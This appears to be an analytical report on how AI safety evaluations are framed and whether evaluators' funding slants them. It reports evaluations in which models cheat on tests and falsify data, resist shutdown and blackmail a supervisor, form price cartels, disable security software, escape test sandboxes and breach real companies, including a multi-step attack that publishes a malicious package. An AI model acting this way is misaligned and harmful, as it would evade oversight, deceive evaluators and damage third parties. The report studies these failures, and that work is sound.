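An unrealistic test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A network without defenders makes an attack look easier than it would be in practice. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by researchers at OpenAI, describes an alternative in which the new model responds to real conversations from the past. Models suspected a test about as often in these replays as in ordinary use, which was not true of traditional evaluations.

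The choice of scenario can determine which model looks better behaved. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security vendor Socket, reports that the simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The article's title comes from a different test, in which AISI gave Astra the opportunity to attack simulated maintainers of open-source software. Astra can be better behaved on everyday coding and still misbehave badly in a scenario that rarely arises in that work. Socket makes this point in the article, but its headline mentions only the attacks.

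Evaluators who compare a model with people must also choose whose times to use and how to average them. METR's time horizon depends on how long people take to do each task, so slower people make the model look more capable. In January, one of the researchers behind the measure wrote on METR's website (METR, 2026) that its skilled professionals were probably slower than top engineers at the labs. When several people completed a task, METR combined their times with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. An ordinary average would have raised the times by about 25%. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes the stronger criticism that METR drew its human times from a very small and biased sample of its peers.

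### Out of how many?

An incident count means little without the number of opportunities. In 2026 AISI found that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken 19 actions targeting real people and organisations on the internet, in 10 of 122 runs. "Nineteen attacks" sounds worse than "no unsanctioned action in 92% of runs". But 17 of the 19 actions came from a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the 122 runs covered several models. The 92% figure therefore probably overstates how often Mythos 5 avoided such actions and understates how often the other models did.

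Safeguards can also obscure which denominator a figure uses. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate dangerous capabilities, warns that measuring knowledge alone overstates risk, while refusal rates alone can understate it. Harm scores cover only the requests that a model answered. If a model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests and gives usable help with four of the other five, its refusal rate is 95%, but 80% of its answers are dangerous. The more useful figure is 4%, the share of all the dangerous requests that it helps with.

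Percentage changes are especially easy to slant. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI predicted that sexual content that breaks its rules would be 40% more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5. The rate would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, or one more violation in every 5,000 of the model's turns in a conversation. OpenAI gave both the relative and absolute figures, called the absolute rate low and disclosed that it had not corrected for comparing several categories at once. It counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. At that threshold, ten categories in which nothing had changed would still yield at least one "significant" change about 65% of the time.

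OpenAI also called the rate of misaligned behaviour in Sol's coding work low in absolute terms. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* restated that rate, about 0.25%, as 1 in 400 tasks and called it "not so comforting". The tasks came from OpenAI employees, and the count covered actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. A developer who gave Sol 20 such tasks a day would see one of these actions about every four working weeks. Whether that is low depends on how serious the action is, and OpenAI's examples included inventing a research result and uploading private data.

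### Three time horizons for one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, METR (2026) estimated Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

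Each rule measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure measures how much Sol demonstrably did without cheating, but it may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures how often Sol could get a passing score by any means. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It added that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate doesn't depend only on Sol.

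A lab's rival could have published "11 hours, behind Claude Mythos Preview", and an investor could have published "over 270 hours". METR instead put all three estimates in one paragraph and based its conclusion on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It believed that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research.

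Most headlines were about the cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* claimed in its full title that Sol did so "more than any model before it", but METR had compared Sol only with public models on one set of agent software. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) was short and informative.

### METR chooses a title

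Even an evaluator that doesn't want to exaggerate has to choose a title. In 2025 METR described how it chose one for the main chart of its trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers had expected AI tools to make them faster, but they took 19% longer when allowed to use them. METR expected many people to see the chart without reading anything else.

One option was to lead with "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The evidence for this was stronger, because the interval for the slowdown came close to zero but stayed far from the developers' own estimates. METR also thought the misjudgement was more likely than the slowdown to hold in other settings. The alternative was "AI Slows Down Developers", which METR suspected might not apply to other ways of working or future models.

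METR chose to put the slowdown in the title because it was confident that it had measured a real effect in these developers, and it worried that playing the effect down would serve its own beliefs. Many of its researchers thought that AI was already impressive and improving quickly. If they were wrong, a title that hid the slowdown would have misled people. METR also included as much context as it could in the title and subtitle, such as how experienced the developers were.

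This is a good argument for reporting an unwelcome result prominently, though the account is METR's own. The choice also had a downside. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, reports that sceptics seized on the study as proof that AI coding was mostly hype.

Coverage of the follow-up went in the opposite direction. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial now seemed to be 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For 47 new developers, the estimate was only 4% faster. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study for that reason. METR thought its estimates probably understated the benefit and called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The *Times* article nevertheless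 reported that METR now put the real effect at "probably a speedup of about 20%". Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, had to correct posts that claimed an 18% boost.

METR wrote that many readers of its time-horizon research had taken a result about software tasks that a computer can score as a claim about all tasks. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR wished it had explained the limit more clearly in places such as the blog post. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, similarly found that the paper made no claim about tasks in general, but that posts on social media did.

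The METR researcher who wrote in January listed other misreadings. A time horizon of four hours doesn't mean that a model can work alone for four hours, or that people should give it every shorter task. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The numbers are also less precise than they look. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the researcher had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

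### The rabbit and the duck

Better wording would not remove every disagreement. Leicht describes a "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. Many evaluations find that a model does x under conditions y. People who already fear x conclude that the model can do x. Sceptics point to y and reply that the evaluator made x happen.

Leicht thinks the alarmed and calm reactions are both often too simple. A dangerous ability may just be a by-product of general progress, and the real concern is whether the model would use it unprompted or whether users can access it. But people outside the laboratory also give models strange instructions, so "you asked it to" is a poor defence of a model that could do serious harm after one bad prompt.

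The AISI incident immediately drew the sceptical reading. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that block cyberattacks, and the programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they then attacked real targets. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson stressed that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. The conditions made the attacks possible but do not fully explain them, because AISI had not authorised the agents to attack real people, and they did so in only 10 of 122 runs under the same conditions.

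Leicht wants evaluators to lead with propensity findings when the worry is loss of control, because these are less open to the objection that someone told the model to misbehave. He also wants them to say whether a result matters for the current model or only as a sign of where the technology is heading. The second suggestion seems more promising, because propensity findings can be just as ambiguous.

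METR called Sol's open cheating and concealment "a reassuring sign", since OpenAI had noticed and reported the behaviour and would presumably notice something worse. METR also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but readers who know about the review may give the reassurance less weight.

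Transformer reported METR's reassurance alongside Apollo Research's finding, from the same release, that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests or better at not mentioning them. Counting its remarks can't distinguish between these explanations.

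## Do paid evaluators publish more alarming findings than unpaid ones?

The best-known cases show no pattern of paid evaluators publishing more alarming findings than unpaid ones. Evaluators have published both alarming and reassuring findings, whether they were funded by lab fees, venture capital, donations or public money.

A handful of cases is weak evidence, though. A proper test would involve collecting many evaluation reports, hiding who paid for them, asking readers to rate how alarming each one sounds relative to its results, and then comparing the ratings by funding source. The study that scored reports against the STREAM criteria did something similar, but it covered the labs' own reports and measured their completeness rather than their tone.

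### Apollo and the labs' fees

Apollo Research is the clearest case of a paid evaluator because it charges the labs whose models it tests. It became widely known in December 2024 for testing OpenAI's o1 for scheming. Venture capital is unlikely to explain how Apollo presented those results, since it became a company with investors only later.

In 2025 Apollo Research tended to pair worrying findings with reassuring comparisons. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* opens with the finding that GPT-5 "demonstrates deceptive tendencies, although at lower rates than o3". GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements, broke explicit promises, or deliberately underperformed to keep its abilities. Apollo also found that the goals in the model's instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was. An evaluator can therefore raise or lower the rate of deception by rewording the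 goal, and readers can't tell from a headline about false measurements how strongly the goal was worded.

Apollo's conclusions about later models were less alarming than the behaviour it reported. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its evaluations, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks, broke rules or denied what it had done, but Apollo judged the model "likely not capable of causing catastrophic harm via scheming". It reached nearly the same conclusion about GPT-5.2, whose scheming it considered broadly comparable to that of other recent models.

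An evaluator can report that a model misbehaves and still conclude that this is tolerable because the model is too weak to do much damage. Such a report gives a lab a conclusion it would be glad to publish and journalists misbehaviour they would be glad to quote. But the evaluator will need a different argument once models are strong.

### Venture capital: Irregular and Andon Labs

Irregular published its most alarming findings about models whose makers it did not name. Its 2026 post *Emergent Cyber Behavior* opens with the claim that AI agents in routine business jobs "are autonomously hacking the systems they operate in". The evidence comes mainly from experiments in which Irregular gave agents three ordinary tasks on the simulated network of a fictional company. One agent was refused access to a restricted document and forged an administrator's credentials to get it. Another was told to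 download a file and switched off the security software that blocked the download. In the third task, two agents drafting social media posts smuggled a password past a filter meant to stop leaks.

The tests were less ordinary than the opening suggests. The agents had standing instructions to find a way past errors and to treat tasks as urgent, though Irregular argues that companies commonly write such instructions. The blocked file was malware. In the third task, a malicious user had asked for a post that included the password. Irregular writes that "no adversarial prompting was involved", probably meaning that nobody told the agents to hack anything, but a reader of the summary would not expect a malicious user in one of only three experiments.

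In its post, Irregular says this behaviour occurred in "a meaningful fraction of runs" but gives no number. It is more careful in the highlights of the full report, where it limits the claim to "the scenarios tested". The post also describes two cases from outside the experiments. In one, from February 2026, a coding agent trying to stop a web server met a login barrier, found another route to full control of the machine, and took it without asking.

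Irish Examiner's *‘Exploit every vulnerability’* was even starker than Irregular's post. It called the agents "rogue" and presented the experiments as a sign that "unforeseen scheming by AIs" may overwhelm cyber defences. It mentioned that Irregular works with OpenAI and Anthropic. But Irregular also develops defences, which is the more relevant interest because its post warns companies that their existing security controls may not hold against agents. The post names no lab, so Irregular's clients had little reason to object to its tone.

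Andon Labs, which Distill Intelligence describes as backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, has published both kinds of headline. In its Vending-Bench test, a model runs a simulated vending machine business over a long period. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location. Its reports on successive Anthropic models went back and forth:

- *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* has the subtitle "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, three earlier Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often.
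- The next report has the subtitle "Misbehaving, with Plausible Deniability". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return of deceptive negotiation and attempts to gain power over competitors. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

The Opus 4.8 report is hard to explain if investors' money steadily pushed Andon Labs towards publishing alarming findings. A company that wants attention could have opened the report with the price-fixing that remained.

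Journalists found much to report about the other models. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs. In the competitive version, it went "to extreme lengths" to beat its rivals and formed a cartel. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported a record average of $11,182 for Opus 5, which had invented supplier bids, broken agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The article also included details that weaken the result. Each model's mission was to make more money than the others, and any message to management received the same noncommittal automatic reply.

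A sceptic could therefore argue that the game rewarded behaviour its makers later condemned. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether coordinating prices counted as collusion, noted that the simulation's rules did not forbid it, and went ahead. But the rules can't explain everything, because models behaved differently in similar games. According to Distill Intelligence's summary, GPT-5.5 outperformed Opus 4.7 in the competitive version without deceiving anyone. That also casts doubt on a conclusion readers might draw from the headline about Opus 4.8, that good behaviour generally costs money.

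### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tests models that are already public, which it can do without the labs' fees or permission. Its 2025 experiments on whether models resist being switched off produced some of the most widely repeated findings in the field.

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a paper on whether people could shut down a dangerous AI system, examines an experiment by Palisade. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

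Nobody had told the models at this stage that they should let the shutdown happen, and they had been asked to finish a task. Palisade also tried telling them to comply:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about allowing shutdown | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| Allow yourself to be shut down | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| The same, even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

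According to Thorstad, Palisade concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown and that this resistance may be difficult to eliminate. The table also supports the conclusion that "clear instructions nearly eliminate shutdown resistance", although Grok 4 needed a very forceful instruction.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, objected in 2025 that Palisade's shutdown instructions were ambiguous. Three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the researchers used Palisade's stronger instruction and added that the way to comply was to carry on to the next problem. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was happening because a more capable system would replace them.

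The second result is stronger evidence against an alarming reading. If the model resisted in order to survive, it should resist more, not less, when it learns that someone is about to wipe and replace it. Confusion about which instruction came first, or a strong tendency to finish the task, fits the evidence better.

Palisade's later results partly address the objection. In the 2026 version of the study, which Thorstad cites, Grok 4 resisted shutdown 67% of the time despite an instruction that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. That instruction is hard to call ambiguous about which command took priority. But it lacks guidance on what the model should do next, which the DeepMind researchers added.

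Thorstad makes three further criticisms. The task involved no significant harm, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. The results come from one study of one task, and the problem lay largely with one of the thirteen models. The last criticism is fair only for the runs that included an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

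Each side had an interest that matched its finding. Palisade's donors give because they worry about losing control of AI, and the objectors worked for a lab. The dispute still progressed because the DeepMind team could run its own version of the test, which is much harder to do when the model is unreleased.

### AISI's reports

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no investors or paying clients, but it needs a public budget and the labs' cooperation. It gave its April 2026 report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a neutral title, "Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities", although its findings were striking. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an undefended corporate network. It completed an average of 22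 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Even the simplest of these numbers, Mythos Preview's score on expert-level tasks, was different in AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.5, perhaps because AISI had changed the set of tasks. Digital Watch reported the score in that comparison as 68.6%.

AISI used stronger language about the July 2026 tests in which agents attacked real people and organisations online. It wrote that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", that this alone deserved attention, and that AISI exists to uncover precisely this kind of behaviour. The last claim may be true, but it is also an argument for AISI's budget. In the same account, though, AISI asked readers to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance". Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quoted that phrase and explained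 that neither of the two models was commercially available in the form AISI had tested.

In its own account, OpenAI instead emphasised that only two of the 19 actions involved its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributed the rest to models "from another lab". It also stressed that the test conditions were unusual, but disclosed that the instructions had identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, which makes the behaviour look worse.

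AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, giving it difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra did, so it could not harm anyone. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked simulated open-source software projects outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

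Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated message. It also often considered that the setting might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI was still studying this and noted that other labs' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before attacking targets outside their task.

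### One model, several evaluators

Evaluators are easier to compare when they test the same model at about the same time, and GPT-6 Astra is the best available case. Most of the table relies on summaries in the system card, so some of the wording is OpenAI's. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds Irregular's own headline and caveats.

| Evaluator and funding | Access | Main result | Main caveat | Wording |
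|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: public money | Short testing period, with the model's reasoning visible | Attacked targets outside the task in 12% of runs, or 0.4% with clearer limits. No sabotage of AI safety research | Astra may have recognised the simulation | "a range of malicious actions" |
| Apollo Research: lab fees, investors | Three days, two with the model's reasoning visible | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra often suspected a test | Low rates "do not provide substantial evidence" |
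| Irregular: lab fees, investors | Sealed environment without internet | Solved 86 of 226 real-world hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol | No success against fully hardened targets | "Sharp Increase in Cyber Capability" |
| SecureBio: grants, contracts, some lab payments | Four working days, with and without refusals | Record virology scores. Refused 82.9% of harmful requests, compared with 66.2% for Sol | Practical value of its best screening-evasion answer uncertain | "highest scores SecureBio had observed" |
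| Gray Swan: private company | Version with safeguards on | Hidden instructions succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases within 15 tries, compared with 27.0% for Sol | Fixed set of 1,810 attacks | "improved robustness" |
| Four unnamed private organisations | Test interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | No serious jailbreaks | OpenAI's criteria for severity | "No jailbreaks that met these criteria" |

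The public body wrote the most alarming sentence about Astra's behaviour, while private organisations wrote the most reassuring ones about its safeguards. On a quick reading, this looks like evidence that paid evaluators please their clients.

Apollo's row doesn't fit that explanation. Astra falsified data about 200 times less often than Sol, and it produced no false labels in the 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm of inaccurate data. A paid evaluator eager to please could have called this a dramatic improvement, but Apollo declined to treat the low rates as evidence that Astra was well aligned. It cited the short testing period and how often Astra showed signs of suspecting a test, which was in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had no comparable figure for Sol because it could not see that model's reasoning.

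AISI's 12% and Apollo's 0.17% don't contradict each other either. AISI gave Astra a nearly impossible hacking challenge, while Apollo gave it data to label for a research project. The difference between the figures is better evidence of which situations lead Astra to misbehave than of how payment affects evaluators' findings.

OpenAI made a stronger claim about the danger of its model Astra than Irregular, the company it had hired, did. Irregular reported that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but OpenAI classified Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, a level defined by success against hardened systems. In tests supervised by OpenAI's own experts, Astra broke into a browser and an operating system. The first browser attack worked on a build without some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted it to the official release after another 12 hours.

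OpenAI also left out two details that make Irregular's findings less dramatic. It mentioned zero-day attacks on browsers, which exploit previously unknown flaws, but not Irregular's disclosure that it had switched off part of the browser's protection in its tests. The browser attack in Irregular's report would therefore not fully compromise an ordinary user's browser. OpenAI also gave Astra's 52% success rate at evading detection without Sol's 51%, although Irregular had reported that Astra was no better than Sol at this. Both omissions make Astra look more powerful. This supports Leicht's argument that labs can welcome frightening capability results, although the Critical label also obliged OpenAI to add expensive safeguards.

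Irregular's report is also uneven. Irregular based its warning on Astra's ability to "consistently" find and exploit serious flaws, but Astra solved only 38% of the challenges. Astra solved none of the challenges at the hardest level, called Elite, but this offers little reassurance because there were only seven, and a model with a one-in-five chance at each would fail all of them about 21% of the time. The difficulty levels also seem rough, since Sol had solved a larger share of the Hard challenges (17%) than of the Easy ones (14%).

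### Why these cases can't isolate the effect of money

These evaluators differ in much more than funding, including their missions, what they study and how they can measure it. Andon Labs wants "to expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm" (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025), and an organisation with that mission will look for problems regardless of who funds it. Palisade studies whether people can keep control of AI, so its results will tend to be about losing control. Irregular specialises in hacking and can report how many challenges a model solved, while Apollo studies deception, which has no natural unit and has to be described.

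Labs also choose their evaluators, which makes paid and unpaid findings harder to compare. If a lab invites only evaluators with a measured style, paid evaluators will sound more moderate than outsiders even if payment doesn't affect what they write. Invited evaluators also receive versions of a model that outsiders can't get, sometimes ones that don't refuse requests. They will therefore find more dangerous abilities than someone testing the public product, even if they report their findings without slant.

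There are too few evaluators to settle much, because even a pattern that looks strong could be due to chance. For example, if labs paid four of eight evaluators, three of the paid ones and one of the others might have alarming records. Even if funding made no difference, chance alone would put at least three of the four alarming records in the paid group about 24% of the time.

A change in one evaluator's funding would be more informative, as it was with Standard & Poor's. Apollo comes closest, because it took on investors when it became a company. In 2025 it concluded that OpenAI's models were probably unable to cause a catastrophe by scheming. In September 2026 it warned that Astra's good behaviour proved little. Astra was a much more capable model that often suspected it was being tested, which would have justified the change in tone under any funding, so the change doesn't show that investors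 who profit from fear influenced Apollo. The comparison also can't show the effect of fees, because Apollo had published rules for paid work in 2025.

Some of the most alarming findings come from the labs themselves. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4 described an experiment in which the model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic published this result despite having ordinary commercial reasons to leave it out.

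Instructions seem to affect findings about behaviour more than funding does. Three evaluators, each with a different kind of funding, found that clearer instructions reduced misbehaviour. Palisade found this with o3 and GPT-5, AISI with Astra's attacks, and Apollo with falsified data, though Apollo's starting rate was already tiny. The drops that Palisade and AISI found were large enough to turn an alarming headline into a calm one. Funding could therefore slant such findings without changing any data, by influencing which version of the instructions an evaluator puts in the headline.

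### Are capability findings presented more starkly than safeguard failures?

The simple model of slant predicts that evaluators who depend on labs will sound alarmed about a model's capabilities and reserved about safeguards that fail. Some of the wording about Astra fits this prediction. Irregular used the phrase "sharp increase" in its headline and thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security, much as it had in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In its summary of SecureBio's work, OpenAI called Astra's score for evading DNA screening "a new high", although the score had risen only from 0.726 to 0.728. The same card reports without comment that the safeguarded version refused 82.9% of harmful requests, so about one in six got through.

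That second contrast is in the lab's wording, and it may be fair. The refusal rate had risen by almost 17 percentage points since Sol, and Gray Swan's figures had also improved, so a calm tone suited the results. A calm description of a safeguard is evidence of slant only when the safeguard has got worse or is plainly inadequate.

The four unnamed paid testers all failed to find a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, while OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that drew out help with attacks, which OpenAI then addressed. OpenAI's searchers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, and one part of their automated work alone used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on advanced chips. Better access and more effort are enough to explain the difference, though one could also suspect the paid testers of not trying very hard. Outsiders can't check either explanation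 because OpenAI named neither the organisations nor their fees.

Several findings contradict the prediction. OpenAI listed the decline in Astra's "monitorability", meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour, among the most important things to know about the launch. OpenAI also admitted that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. AISI reported that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyber tests, and warned that this could undermine the monitoring it planned to rely on. A monitor also has less to read when a model can do more without visible reasoning. AISI found that Astra could solve maths problems without writing out any reasoning that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, but cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before.

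AISI doesn't charge labs, so its bluntness is weak evidence about how evaluators who depend on labs report their findings. SecureBio's GPT-5.5 evaluation is better evidence because OpenAI covered its costs, and SecureBio still published the drop in refusals since GPT-5.4. Its caveat about the content filters favoured OpenAI, but any careful evaluator would have had to include it.

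## How did Irregular and its clients describe the test failures of 2026?

In 2026 Irregular had to report that models it was testing for hacking ability had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, and had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Irregular and the labs each gave an account, so readers can compare several descriptions of Irregular's failure, which they can rarely do with an ordinary evaluation finding.

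### From April to September

The search began after a different accident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Irregular did not run that test. OpenAI, which disclosed the breach on 21 July, states that it happened "during an internal evaluation", in which its models found and combined several security flaws. Some coverage has confused this breach with those that involved Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), for example, wrongly lists Hugging Face among them.

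Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by searching its own records for anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day after finding suspicious transcripts. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

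Anthropic examined 141,006 runs and found six in which its model Claude had reached real systems. In each, Claude was playing capture the flag and had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, taking credentials and reaching a production database. In all four, it recognised that the company was real but continued. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the problem went unnoticed for about three months.

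On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also broken into a real website whose name matched a fictional target. OpenAI disclosed this on 4 August. Meta confirmed a similar case that week and promised a full retrospective. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta had learned of the case from Irregular.

Google confirmed its own case on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes how Google's model, Gemini, got into three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository.

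These disclosures add up to eight breached organisations. The true number may be lower, because Irregular says several clients' models attacked the same domain. It may also be higher, because Irregular's published findings gave no total.

### Misconfiguration or misunderstanding?

The labs' posts are one source for how the parties described the fault. Irregular gave its position through a spokesperson, quoted by Martin (2026) in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, and in its post-mortem of 14 August, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said more at a conference in November, and Bloomberg reported his remarks in *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

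| Source | The cause | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | A "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration" | "Basic techniques", but "extensive lengths" in one case |
| OpenAI, 4 August | A "testing-environment misconfiguration" | No "sophisticated sandbox escape or a zero-day" |
| Irregular's spokesperson, quoted by Martin, 7 August | "The exact same evaluation-environment issue" | No "sophisticated cyber action" |
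| Irregular, 14 August | Internet access "unintentionally made available"; "human oversight" in choosing the name | Nothing "particularly notable" |
| Lahav, quoted by Bloomberg, 3 November | "A misunderstanding due to an error" | Did not subvert the safeguards |

OpenAI's reference to a misconfiguration places the fault in Irregular's environment, since the blame for a wrong setting usually falls on whoever set up the system. Anthropic refers instead to a misunderstanding, which involves two parties and so implies shared fault.

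Some evidence suggests a real misunderstanding. A source told Axios that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected the tests to run. Irregular also promised to document each test's setup with its clients to prevent future misunderstandings. If the two sides had different tests in mind, correcting one setting would not prevent the same thing from happening with another evaluator.

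In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, Irregular's technology chief, Omer Nevo, went further and attributed the malicious package partly to instructions that Anthropic had given its model and that Irregular could not see. Anthropic had already conceded that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had stated that it had internet access. But the prompt would have been accurate if Irregular's environment had been sealed, as Irregular says it intended.

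The labs also gained from blaming the test environment. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). Customers buy Claude, not Irregular's test environment, so this explanation protects Anthropic's product. Anthropic also contrasted its case with OpenAI's, saying it had found the incidents through its own review and that its newest model had stopped. But it warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, and it published details that made its models look bad. For example, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated.

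OpenAI had just admitted that its models had escaped from a test by exploiting an unknown flaw, so it had good reason to stress that nothing of the kind had happened at Irregular. The published facts support that claim.

Google chose to say nothing in public until a newspaper found out. According to The Irish Times, it argued that disclosure was unnecessary because the models had done no damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also argued its safety checks had worked as intended. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said the model "stopped" in all three cases, though it did so only after entering the companies' systems. Google told the three companies, and a spokesperson said it had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during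 testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

### How sophisticated were the attacks?

Irregular's denial of "a sophisticated cyber action" is fair for most of the incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both described basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Irregular added that one affected company lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could easily attack it.

Martin pointed out that the denial is much less convincing for the malicious package. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish the package, an email address to open the account and, it seemed, a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, failed, and then found an email provider that didn't require one. After a security company's scanner installed the package, Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. No single step required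 rare technical skill, but the model kept working through a long plan despite repeated obstacles, which is what Anthropic meant by "extensive lengths". Irregular's post-mortem did not discuss this case.

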